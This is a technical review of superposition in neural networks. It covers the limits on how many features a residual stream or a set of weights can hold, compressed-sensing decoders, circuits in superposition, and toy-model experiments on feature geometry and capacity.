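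Shi and colleagues show that if N features in d dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, even the best linear readouts leave at least a fraction 1 − d/N of the features' total variance unexplained. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 99.6%. They conclude that a feature may be present in the representation even if a linear probe (a linear readout trained to predict the feature) scores poorly.

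### The limit for every combination

The typical-case limit tolerates rare failures. A worst-case guarantee has to cover every combination of k active features, including one in which all the overlaps have the same sign. If no overlap exceeds ε and no strength exceeds 1, the interference is at most kε. A threshold of ½ is therefore safe for every combination if

kε ≤ ½

For a million random directions at d = 4,096, the largest overlap is about 0.11, so this guarantees only 4 active features. The guarantee is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that one feature has k neighbors at the largest overlap, but the true worst case is not much better. For a typical feature in this set, activating the 8 others with the largest positive overlaps would lift its reading above ½ even though it is inactive. A random choice of 8 active features would do this with probability below 10^-29.

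More regular arrangements give better guarantees. The Reed–Solomon construction with 16.8 million directions has overlaps of at most 3/64, which allows 10 active features. Kerdock codes, with 8.4 million directions and overlaps of at most 1/64, allow 32, although a reading can fall exactly on the threshold in the most extreme case. Because of the Welch bound, no arrangement of millions of directions at this width can do appreciably better by this test.

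Whether the worst case matters depends on which combinations of features occur in text. Vompa's theorem averages over random directions for one fixed combination, so a given set of directions may still fail on some combinations. If the average failure rate is 1%, at least nine in ten random sets fail on no more than 10% of combinations. However, real features are not active independently of each other, and training can adapt their directions to common combinations. As Vompa notes, features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", may have similar directions and strengthen each other's readings. Features in an unusual combination, such as "Christmas in July", do not strengthen each other in this way. Random directions are therefore a useful benchmark, but trained models could do better on familiar text and worse on unfamiliar text.

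### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg and colleagues asked how wide the stream must be if the designer can choose both the feature directions and the readouts. They distinguish linear representation, where the stream is a weighted sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, where a dot product between the stream and a fixed probe vector recovers each feature's value to within an error t. A model can have linear representation without linear accessibility, because recovering the values may require a nonlinear decoder.

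A width of order k² log N is enough to read back each of N features with error below a fixed t, for every combination of at most k active features with values between −1 and 1. The proof takes random directions whose overlaps are all below t/k and uses each direction as its own probe, so the interference from k features is below t. Overlaps of t/k require a width of order (log N)/(t/k)², which is of order k² log N when t is fixed.

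Their main theorem shows that no choice of directions and probes can do much better. The width must be at least of order

(k²/log k) log(N/k)

The proof uses the N × N matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the response of probe i to feature j at strength 1. The matrix has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1 because each probe must read its own feature correctly.

No row can have 2k off-diagonal entries larger than t/k in absolute value, because at least k of them would have the same sign, and if the features corresponding to those k entries were all active, their combined interference would exceed t. Garg and colleagues show that a table whose rank is too low must contain a row with that many large entries.

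The proof starts from Alon's theorem that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere has high rank. If d is too small, any group of r features therefore contains two that interfere strongly, meaning that the probe for one responds to the other by more than t/k. The proof then uses a graph with a point for each feature and a line between each pair that interferes strongly. Every group of r points in this graph contains at least one line.

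Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, implies that such a graph has at least N²/(2r) − N/2 lines. Each line stands for at least one large entry in the table, so some row has at least N/(2r) − ½ of them. With r = N/(4k + 1), this equals 2k, which contradicts the limit on each row. The width must therefore be large enough to satisfy Alon's theorem. The factor of log k between the upper and lower bounds comes from the extra logarithm in Alon's theorem.

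The lower bound holds when t is larger than √5 k^(3/2)/√N. For a million features and an allowed error of ½, that covers up to 36 active features. Shi and colleagues state narrower conditions, with t below ½, k at most a constant times log N, and N sufficiently large. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so it shows how the required width grows but not what width a particular model needs. Doubling the number of active features requires roughly four times the width in the worst case and twice the width for typical combinations.

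Adding a bias and an activation function after each dot product does not change this scaling. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for features that are either 0 or 1, when a probe only has to read higher if its feature is present than if it is absent. An activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never reverses the order of two readings. If a probe sometimes reads higher when its feature is absent than when it is present, no such function can separate the two cases. ReLU can still greatly reduce the average error, because it removes small errors on absent features.

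### Representation vectors and probe vectors

Interference from feature j on feature i depends on b_i · a_j, where a_j is the representation vector that the model adds to the stream for feature j and b_i is the probe vector that reads feature i. Features can therefore be readable even when their representation vectors point in almost the same direction.

The construction by Garg and colleagues uses nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, c_N and two shared vectors, a* and b*:

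a_i = c_i + λa* and b_i = c_i + λb*

The product b_i · a_j expands into c_i · c_j plus three small terms that contain a* or b*. Any two representation vectors share the component λa*, so their cosine similarity is about λ²/(1 + λ²). With λ = 3, this is about 0.9, while the cosine similarity between a feature's own representation and probe vectors is only about 0.1.

If a* and b* are exactly orthogonal to each other and to every c_i, which takes two extra dimensions, the shared components cause no additional interference. But they also make the vectors longer. With λ = 3, each vector is about 3.2 times as long as c_i, so a readout amplifies random noise in the stream by the same factor.

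Limits on vector length rule out the most extreme overlap between features. If representation and probe vectors have length at most 1 and every reading is accurate to within 0.1, a feature's two vectors must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. The theorem then limits the cosine similarity of two different features' representation vectors to about 0.55, which is still a lot of overlap.

The same distinction applies to sparse autoencoders, where the encoder weights that detect a latent often point in a different direction from its decoder weights. Garg and colleagues write that researchers have been unsure whether the encoder or the decoder contains the "true" feature directions, and argue that a feature can have both an encoder direction and a decoder direction. Large overlaps between decoder directions therefore do not prove that the features interfere.

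### Compressed sensing and nonlinear decoders

The quadratic width requirement applies when the decoder takes a separate dot product for each feature. Decoders from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, estimate all the features together. With these decoders, a width of order k log(N/k) is enough to recover every combination of k active features exactly, including their strengths.

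One such decoder, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed vector. Another, matching pursuit, finds the direction with the largest dot product with the vector, subtracts that feature's contribution and repeats on the remainder. A correctly removed feature no longer interferes with the others.

Active features can be recovered from a stream vector because different sparse combinations of features produce different vectors. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) use a condition that guarantees this to define accessible features, instead of requiring linear probes. For any list of values v with at most 2k nonzero entries, the sum of the feature directions scaled by those values must have length at least γ‖v‖, for some fixed γ above zero. If two lists with k active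 features each gave the same stream vector, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and would produce the zero vector. The condition allows this only if the difference is zero, so the two lists must be identical. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability if the width is at least a constant times log N, for fixed k and γ.

Active features can be read back even when some pairwise overlaps are large. Shi and colleagues explain that a guarantee based only on the largest overlap covers up to about √d active features, while conditions on whole groups of directions can guarantee many more. For random directions without noise, David Donoho and Jared Tanner found that basis pursuit succeeds on most inputs with up to about d/(2 ln(N/d)) active features when N is much larger than d. At d = 4,096 and N = 1 million, this is roughly 370 features, ten times the limit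 for linear readout with a threshold of ½.

It is unclear how much of this extra capacity transformers use. A neuron takes one dot product and applies one nonlinear function, so it cannot run basis pursuit by itself. Several layers together could run an iterative decoder, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement such algorithms. If transformers do this, they may store features too densely for a standard sparse autoencoder to find, because its encoder also takes only one dot product per latent. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

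Vompa tested iterative encoders on layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B, using a dictionary four times the stream's width and 32 active latents. Replacing the model's activations with a standard encoder's reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 0.100, compared with 0.041 for matching pursuit. Another iterative method raised the loss by 0.098 after 4 steps and by 0.132 after 16. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very strong activations, which matching pursuit can subtract first. The result suggests that removing strong features helps reveal weaker ones, but it doesn't show that the model itself decodes features this way.

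### Reading features and computing with them

A network also has to compute new features from those it reads, and errors in one layer affect the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2* analyzes a network that contains many small circuits, only a few of which are active on any input. Active circuits cause errors in inactive ones, and these errors can then affect the active circuits in the next layer. In this construction, the number of circuits grows only as the square of the network's width, up to logarithmic factors, and falls as the square of the number active at once.

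The analysis covers networks without a residual stream, and a different design might do better. But a more general result also has a quadratic limit. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) that a network of width d can compute at most on the order of d²/log d yes-or-no functions, for certain families of such functions and under assumptions about depth and parameters. The width needed to store yes-or-no features grows only with the logarithm of their number. A stream may therefore have room for many more features than the layers reading from it can compute.

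## Counting arguments: features a model knows and features it carries at once

A language model may have a feature for Welsh place names. When the text is Python code, that feature is inactive and takes up no room in the residual stream. But the weights that detect Welsh place names and add the feature's direction to the stream stay in the model for any text. The total number of features, N, is therefore limited mainly by the weights, and the number of features active at once, k, mainly by the residual stream vector.

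Activation rates connect N and k. If feature i is active on a fraction p_i of tokens, then

average k = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

For example, a million features that are each active on one token in 20,000 give an average of 50 active features.

*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) turns a limit on active features into a limit on total features by assuming that every feature is active at the same rate p. Its formula, from compressed sensing, allows at most d/(p ln(1/p)) features in d dimensions. For Pythia-410M, a small open language model with a width of 1,024, the paper puts p at 0.8% and gets about 27 features per dimension. That is roughly 27,000 features in total, with about 220 active on a typical token.

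This total depends heavily on the assumption that all features occur at equal rates. Adding a million features that each occur on one token in a million would multiply the total by 37 but raise the average k by only 1. Because rare features take up so little of the vector's capacity, any firm limit on N has to come from the weights.

### How many directions the weights can store

Nearly all of a transformer's weights belong to vectors of width d that read from the residual stream or write to it. Each feed-forward neuron has d incoming weights, which read from the stream, and d outgoing weights, which write to it. The attention matrices also consist of such vectors. A model with P parameters therefore has about P/d of them. If every feature needs a separately learned direction, the model can have on the order of P/d features, or half that if each feature needs one vector for writing and another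 for reading.

The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, has 32 layers with 11,008 feed-forward neurons each. Each neuron has two incoming vectors and one outgoing vector, which makes 1.06 million vectors across all layers. The attention layers add 0.52 million, and the token embeddings and output vectors add 64,000. The total is 1.64 million vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The table compares this count with the largest of the earlier packing guarantees at an overlap of 0.2. For GPT-2, that guarantee comes from the Reed–Solomon construction, and for the two wider models it comes from picking vectors one at a time.

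| Model | Width d | Parameters P | Vectors in the weights, P/d | Directions guaranteed to fit at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 768 | 124 million | 160,000 | 390 million |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 6.7 billion | 1.64 million | 1.9 × 10^35 |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 175 billion | 14 million | 2.7 × 10^106 |

All three models have far too few weights to store a separate vector for every nearly orthogonal direction that fits. The gap widens with size. A typical layer has about 12d² weights, enough for 12d vectors of length d, so a model with L layers can store P/d ≈ 12Ld vectors. That number grows in proportion to the width, while the number of directions that fit grows exponentially.

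P/d is only a rough limit. Several neurons can write one feature together, so feature directions need not match individual weight vectors. The weights still have to specify the N × d coordinates of N unrelated directions, but they could do so at low precision. A direction whose coordinates are all ±1/√d takes only d bits, so d 16-bit weights could in principle describe 16 such directions.

Trained models seem to store much less than 16 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. On random data, memorization leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used synthetic facts. At these rates, LLaMA 7B could specify 3.3 to 5.9 million directions at one bit per coordinate.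 Low precision therefore raises the limit by a factor of two to four, much less than the gap in the table.

### Fitting many circuits into one network

A model also needs parameters to work out when each feature should be active. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel estimate how many it needs for whole circuits, meaning small networks that each carry out a task. Fitting T unrelated circuits with n parameters each into one large network takes on the order of kTn parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, if each input activates only k of the circuits. The number of circuits that fit therefore grows with the large network's parameter count, and can far exceed the number that would fit if every circuit had its own neurons.

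Bushnaq and Mendel also describe a limit that applies to any construction. Each circuit takes some minimum number of bits to specify. If the circuits have nothing in common, the large network's weights must contain at least the sum of those minimums.

An August 2025 correction to the post acknowledged that some of the mathematics was wrong. The original noise estimate held for one layer, but noise grew too fast over several. *Circuits in Superposition 2* attributes the growth to noise that passes from active circuits into inactive ones and back. An inactive circuit's activations are zero, but its weights are still part of the network's matrices and act on any noise that reaches them. Unless something suppresses this noise, it grows by a factor of about √(Tw/d) per layer, where w is the width of a circuit and d the width of the network. This factor is above 1 because Tw is larger than d in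 superposition.

The corrected construction assigns each circuit neuron to several network neurons, and any two circuits' neurons share at most one network neuron. It also assumes that circuits tolerate a little noise while inactive. A network neuron that serves only inactive circuits then receives an input of zero or less, and its ReLU outputs zero, so noise can pass only through the few neurons that active circuits use. The number of circuits still grows in proportion to the number of weights, so the original post's main conclusion still holds.

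*Rotations in Superposition* tests the corrected framework on a network whose weights were set by hand to perform many small rotations, each on its own pair of inputs. The framework worked when T(w/d)² was below 0.004. Superposition also requires T to be larger than d/w, and both conditions can hold only if the network's width d is more than 250 times a circuit's width w. With circuits four neurons wide, a network would therefore need more than 1,000 neurons per layer for superposition to help in this regime. One of the post's authors commented that networks small enough to run on a laptop left little room for superposition.

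### When features share structure

Parameter limits are much weaker when features have something in common, because the weights can specify the common part once. Suppose an attention head in LLaMA 7B copies information from the previous token. The head applies the same matrices to every token, so it gives the model a direction for "the previous token was X" for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Specifying 32,000 unrelated directions would take 131 million numbers, but the head's matrices contain only 2.1 million in total.

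These directions all lie in a 128-dimensional space, the size of the head's short vectors, so two of them typically overlap by about 0.09 instead of 0.016. This overlap does little harm because only one token can come immediately before the current one, so these features are never active together.

Combinations of existing features take even fewer bits to specify. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so 39 bits are enough to specify a feature that is active when both members of a given pair are active (their AND). An unrelated direction at d = 4,096 takes 4,096 bits even at one bit per coordinate.

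Shared structure also has drawbacks. *Circuits in Superposition 2* warns that when circuits do similar things, their errors can add up systematically instead of partly canceling. If some circuits use the outputs of others, the weights also have to specify those connections.

### Storing features and computing them

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use this kind of counting to limit what a network can compute. The inputs are N yes-or-no features, and the network has to output M chosen ANDs of two inputs in a given order. The architecture is fixed, so the parameters alone determine which ANDs it computes. There are about (N²/2)^M possible lists of ANDs, and each needs a different setting of the parameters. The parameters must therefore contain at least about

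M log₂(N²/2) bits

A million ANDs of a million inputs require 39 million bits, or roughly half that if the outputs can come in any order.

A network still needs on the order of M log M bits even if it is wrong on a fixed fraction, below half, of the inputs in which one of the listed pairs is active. Allowing errors could reduce the number of bits if one parameter setting were close enough for several lists, but Adler and Shavit choose lists that differ on so many inputs that no single setting can be mostly right for two of them.

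If a network has a fixed number of d × d weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, its width d must be at least of order √(M log M), which gives the previous section's ceiling of d²/log d computed features. At 3.6 bits per weight, a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds 60 million bits, enough to specify about 1.5 million ANDs of a million features. The bound applies to networks that must be able to compute any list in the family. A network built for one list may need far fewer bits if that list follows a simple rule.

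Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this bound, with a width of order √M log M. For the simplest case, in which each input feeds at most one AND, it works as follows:

1. Each AND gets its own random set of neurons, which may partly overlap with the sets of other ANDs.
2. Each of the two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the set, and a bias subtracts 1. After the ReLU, the neurons are at 1 only if both inputs are active.
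3. The next layer averages over the set, which dilutes stray signals from overlapping sets.
4. A threshold removes the remaining noise, so errors do not build up when many such networks follow one another.

Inputs that feed many ANDs need a different arrangement. Adler and Shavit report that in later experiments, small networks trained by gradient descent learned to give each output its own set of neurons. The construction assumes at most two active inputs. Extending it to k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor of order k2^k log N, and at k = 50 the 2^k alone is about 10^15. The construction is therefore little help in explaining how a language model with dozens of active features could work.

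*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that computes the AND of every pair of its N inputs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires if at least two of them are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons that connect to both members of a pair gives an estimate of that pair's AND. Other active inputs can also make these neurons fire, but when few inputs are active, this is rare enough for the average to be accurate. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, a width of order √N, ignoring powers of log N, is enough to compute all the ANDs if the number of active inputs and the allowed error are fixed.

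This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit, even though a width of √N yields N²/2 outputs, because the limit comes from the bits needed to specify a list of outputs, and "all pairs" takes almost no bits to describe. Shi and colleagues also attribute the difference to the task. The advantage disappears if later layers use a particular selection of the ANDs, because their weights then have to specify which ones to read.

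Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random incoming weights makes all pairwise ANDs of its inputs readable when those inputs are not in superposition. A researcher may therefore be able to read a feature from a layer's activations even if training never produced it and no later layer uses it.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds a much smaller width requirement by counting only the vector that stores the inputs. If the directions are random and each pair of features has its own readout neuron, a width between 2 and 16 times k ln N is enough, provided that k is small compared with N. The exact multiple depends on the neurons' biases and on whether the average number of errors or only the chance of any error must be small. The bottleneck is then the number of readout neurons rather than the size of the stored vector, since a million features would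 need about 500 billion neurons.

Computing several steps in a row takes more width. Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with error-correcting layers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their network can imitate a circuit with about d^1.5 yes-or-no features per layer on nearly all inputs with few active features. At d = 4,096, d^1.5 is about 260,000, but the ignored factors can be enormous. Shi and colleagues note that one of the Hänni theorems, for inputs not in superposition, contains the eighth power of log N, which is about 2.5 × 10^10 for a million features. These theorems describe how the required width grows with N but don't give usable estimates for real models.

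### How many bits one vector holds

The residual stream also has a limit of its own, because computers store its coordinates with finite precision. If each coordinate lies between −R and R, and values closer together than δ are indistinguishable, each coordinate has at most 1 + 2R/δ distinguishable values. A vector of width d can therefore represent at most

(1 + 2R/δ)^d

different messages. With unlimited precision there would be no such limit, since a single coordinate could encode any amount of information in its decimal places. At 16 bits per coordinate, a vector of width 4,096 holds at most 65,536 bits.

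Specifying which features are active takes far fewer. Each of 50 active features out of a million takes 19.9 bits to specify, or 997 bits in all. Their order doesn't matter, which saves log₂(50!), or 214 bits:

log₂ (1,000,000 choose 50) ≈ 782 bits

Specifying which of a million features are active takes 782 bits, or 1.2% of the vector's 65,536 bits. Recording each active feature's strength to 8 bits would bring the total to about 1,180 bits. With 34 million features instead of a million, specifying the active ones would take only about 250 more bits. Even if noise hid everything except the sign of each coordinate, the vector would still hold 4,096 bits, about five times the 782 required.

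If bits were the only limit, the vector could specify about 7,800 active features out of a million, nearly twice its number of dimensions. With random directions and a threshold of ½, interference limits a linear readout to about 37 active features. The bit count allows any code, even one in which a tiny change to one coordinate represents a completely different set of features. Layers that read features with dot products cannot use such a code.

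Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text one vector can convey to a language model in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. Given an optimized input vector, a model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly, which they concluded was still far below the vector's theoretical capacity. The result is weak evidence about features, because the vector came from optimization and not from the model reading text. The follow-up study *Progressive Cramming* (2026) attributes the high capacity to how easily such a vector can steer the model through its attention layers, and not to a dense encoding of meaning.

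### Turnover between layers

If layers erase some features and add others, the whole network can use more features than the stream holds at any one depth. A later layer can also reuse an erased feature's direction for a different one.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* gives evidence of erasure in a four-layer transformer, where some components write information to the residual stream and later ones remove it. Elhage and colleagues had suspected this kind of cleanup. However, a feature stays in the stream until some layer cancels it, and *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) cites a claim by Yun and colleagues that important features from the early layers of the language model BERT should therefore persist in later ones. Neither finding shows how many features a large language model replaces from layer to layer.

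Even moderate turnover would make a large difference. Suppose that each of 32 layers receives a stream with a million possible features, and that a tenth of them are replaced by new ones from one layer to the next. The network then uses 4.1 million different features. If 50 features are active at each layer and a tenth of those are also replaced each time, about 205 different features are active while the network processes one token, though never more than 50 at once.

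Turnover adds no weights, and erasing a feature also uses weights. The 4.1 million features in this example are more than twice the 1.64 million vectors in LLaMA 7B. A model of that size could have that many features only if most of them shared structure or if its weights specified their directions at low precision.

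## Small trained networks that trade feature benefit against interference

The theorems and counts so far set out limits on what a network could store, but they don't show which arrangement training produces. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of its features. Researchers therefore train very small networks on artificial data whose features they have chosen, and read the feature directions from the weights.

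### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues used a list x of N feature values as the input. Each value is zero with a set probability and otherwise uniformly random between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a d × N matrix W, with d smaller than N, and then tries to recover the list from the resulting d numbers:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column w_i of W is the direction of feature i and also serves as its readout. The N biases in b are learned too. The narrow vector stands in for the residual stream, and the ReLU for the nonlinearity of a layer that reads it. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance I_i:

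L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

In one experiment, the network had to fit five features of different importance into two dimensions. When all the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was active 20% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 10%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, or 80 in 20, followed a similar pattern. As features were active less often, the less important ones began to share dimensions first and the most important ones last. Without the ReLU, the network kept only the most important features, as many as it had dimensions, no matter how rarely features were active.

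Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by two competing terms, feature benefit and interference. For the linear network, the loss is roughly

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i · w_j)²

The first sum falls as more features get vectors of length 1. The second sum grows with every overlap, positive or negative, and in a linear network it always outweighs the benefit of keeping more than d features.

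A ReLU changes the second sum. If feature i alone is active, at strength 1, the interference on feature j becomes I_j ReLU(w_i · w_j + b_j)². Negative overlaps now add nothing to the sum. A negative bias also removes the interference from small positive overlaps, but it lowers the readings of active features, so training lengthens their vectors to compensate.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case by hand. Two independent yes-or-no features, f₁ and f₂, are each active with probability p, and the network has a single number h to store them.

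If the network stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, the squared error is 1 whenever the second is active, so the expected error is p.

If the network gives the features opposite directions, then h = f₁ − f₂, and the readouts are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). These are exact unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². In that case h is 0, so both readouts are 0 and the squared error is 2. The expected error is therefore 2p².

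Sharing is better when 2p² is less than p, which means p is below one half. At p = 1%, dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.01, and sharing gives a loss of 0.0002. If the network has a bias, it can output a dropped feature's average value, p, instead of 0, which lowers the loss from dropping to p(1 − p) and the threshold to one third.

Without the ReLU, the best linear estimate of either feature would explain only half of its variance, however small p is, because each feature contributes half the variance of h. The ReLU readout leaves only a fraction p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, or about 1% at p = 1%.

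The threshold depends on the features' relative importance. Suppose errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first. Dropping the less important feature then gives a loss of p or Ip, whichever is smaller, and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p². If the features are equally important, the threshold is still 1/2, but if one matters ten times as much as the other, sharing gives the lower loss only when p is below 1/11.

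Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off by varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the activation probability from 100% to 1%. They trained ten networks at each setting and averaged all but the worst. Their "phase diagram" has three regions, in which the second feature is absent, shares the dimension or occupies it alone. The boundaries are sharp because the best arrangement changes where two loss curves cross. The theoretical version of the diagram compares only a few candidate arrangements. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for networks without a bias term and found another region, where both features are frequent and important. There the two features point in nearly the same direction, and the network stores a blend of them.

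Three features in two dimensions can also be stored along the earlier triangle of directions, 120 degrees apart. The ReLU readout is then exact when one feature is active, gives ½ for each active feature when two are active, and fails when all three are active. The table gives the expected squared error for yes-or-no features of equal importance, with vectors of length 1 and no biases.

| Arrangement | Expected squared error | Best of the three when |
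|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular directions, third feature dropped | p | p is above 1/2 |
| One opposite pair, third feature perpendicular | 2p² | p is between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Three directions 120 degrees apart | 1.5p² + 1.5p³ | p is below 1/3 |

The triangle is therefore the best choice for sparse features, even though it fails completely when all three features are active. At p = 5%, that happens on one input in 8,000.

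### Polygons and other regular shapes

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, each feature took up half a dimension on average, because the features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Other networks contained tetrahedra (four features in three dimensions), triangles, pentagons and square antiprisms (eight features in three dimensions). During training, features jumped between types of arrangement, and the loss dropped suddenly at some of these jumps.

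The shapes lay in orthogonal subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the others in its own shape. This keeps interference rare even when many features are active. With 400 features each active 5% of the time, about 20 are active on a typical input, but two or more of the five features in a given pentagon are active together on only 2.3% of inputs.

At a given sparsity, doubling the width d doubled the number of features these networks learned, whereas the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit grows exponentially with d. The densest of the shapes, the square antiprism, holds 2.7 features per dimension. At that density, a stream 4,096 wide would hold about 10,900 features. A language model with millions of features would need a much denser arrangement, in which each feature overlaps with many others. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was at least partly peculiar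 to the toy model.

The geometry also changes when some features are active more often than others. In a pentagon of five features, each active 5% of the time, making one feature more frequent pushed the others away from it, and making it rarer let them move closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution switched to two opposite pairs that left it out. Gradient descent often failed to make such switches and settled on a worse arrangement, so the directions in a trained network may not be the best ones for its data.

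### Feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the width as a budget that training divides among features. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum includes j = i. A feature whose direction is orthogonal to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has 0. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each corner of a triangle has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. Shi and colleagues point out that this is the same quantity as the "dimensionality" that Elhage and colleagues used to identify their shapes.

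The capacities of all N features add up to at most d. The proof uses the N × N table of dot products w_i · w_j. Its columns g₁, …, g_N span a space of at most d dimensions. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto that space and e_i the i-th coordinate axis. The i-th entry of g_i is w_i · w_i. Because g_i lies in the space, this entry also equals g_i · Pe_i. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

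C_i = (g_i · Pe_i)² / ‖g_i‖² ≤ ‖Pe_i‖²

The squared lengths ‖Pe_i‖² add up to the dimension of the space, which is at most d.

This bound limits the average capacity per feature but not the number of features. A million random directions in a stream 4,096 wide have capacities of about 0.004 each, for a total of 4,079. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, a feature's capacity C_i is the squared correlation between the feature and its linear readout. This is consistent with the earlier result that linear readouts of a million such features leave 99.6% of the variance unexplained.

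Training divides the network's limited capacity among features according to marginal benefit. If two features each have part of a dimension, a little more capacity must reduce the loss equally for both, because otherwise moving capacity from one to the other would lower the loss. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss at less than this common rate, and a whole dimension if the last small amount still reduces it at a higher rate. Features share capacity only when it has diminishing returns, because if each increase helps more than the one before, the best allocation gives each feature either a whole dimension or nothing.

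Scherlis and colleagues calculated the allocation for a network that must output Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. The network has d neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and it adds up the results. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σ_i (‖w_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of x_i⁴. The first sum penalizes wrong weights on the squares x_i². The second penalizes products x_i x_j in the network's output, since the target contains none. A rarely active feature must take larger values to keep its variance at 1, which raises κ. Sparsity therefore makes the loss from interference small relative to the benefit of representing a feature.

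The best capacity for feature i is

C_i = ((κ − 1)v_i/λ − 2) / (κ − 3)

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula falls outside that range, with λ set so that the capacities add up to d. The formula holds for κ above 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. At or below 3, the d most important features get a dimension each and the rest get nothing.

Suppose a feature is active with probability p and, when active, its values are uniformly distributed around zero. Its kurtosis κ is 1.8/p, and features begin to share dimensions once p falls below 60%. At p = 5%, κ is 36, and features share dimensions if their importance lies between 0.057λ and λ, a 17.5-fold range.

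The rule shows roughly how much importance would have to vary at the scale of a language model for a feature to get its own dimension or be dropped. If a network had 4,096 dimensions and a million features, each active on one token in 20,000, and all but one were equally important, the remaining feature would need to be about 240 times as important as the others to get its own dimension. The network would drop it if it were less than 1.3% as important. These figures are only an illustration, because language models aren't trained on this quadratic loss.

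In both toy models, very important features get their own dimensions and very unimportant ones are dropped, but the geometry differs. In the quadratic model, all features that share dimensions form one large group instead of many small shapes. Capacity also changes smoothly with importance, whereas in Elhage and colleagues' model it stays near one half over a wide range.

### Correlated features

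So far, the features have been independent. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on correlated features, which always became active together but at unrelated strengths. When there was room, the networks gave these features perpendicular directions. With two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, and the overlaps were between directions from different sets. When there was too little room, the networks placed correlated features side by side, and with even less room they merged them into one direction. Features that were never active together tended to get opposite directions.

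Whether correlated features merged depended on sparsity. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, all six features had separate directions when each pair was active on at most 5% of inputs. At 5–15%, the two features in one pair merged into a single direction, and at 25–50% the same happened in all three pairs.

Correlated features, such as "Christmas" and "December", can also strengthen each other's readings. Suppose two words always appear together and the network stores both along the same direction, with vectors of squared length ½. When both are present, each word's reading is 1, with ½ from its own vector and ½ from the other's. If one ever appears alone, both read as ½.

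*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows this effect on real text. The networks have the same form as the toy model, but each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. Many words tend to occur together, so a modest number of dimensions captures much of the variation. In one network, the reading for "Beatles" is close to zero when it is the only word present, but in real passages the reading explains more than half of the word's variance. Other words improve the reading in 81% of the passages that contain "Beatles". When similar words appear without it, a negative bias and the ReLU suppress most of the false signal.

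Networks are more likely to use correlations this way when their layers are narrow or when they are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Giving each of N features a vector of length 1 and filtering out the interference requires a total squared length of N, compared with d for storing only the d strongest patterns of variation. In a test with 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, networks with fewer than 6 dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with 6 to 10 dimensions used opposite pairs, and those with 12 gave every feature its own dimension. In the text networks, words formed clear topical clusters at a width of 200. The clusters were weaker at 800, but weight decay restored them.

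One network with 800 dimensions gives a rough count for realistic data. At a recovery cutoff of 0.5, a linear decoder could read 522 of the most frequent words, and another 4,073 required a nonlinear decoder. Together that is 5.7 words per dimension, about twice the density of the square antiprism, though the cutoff is lenient.

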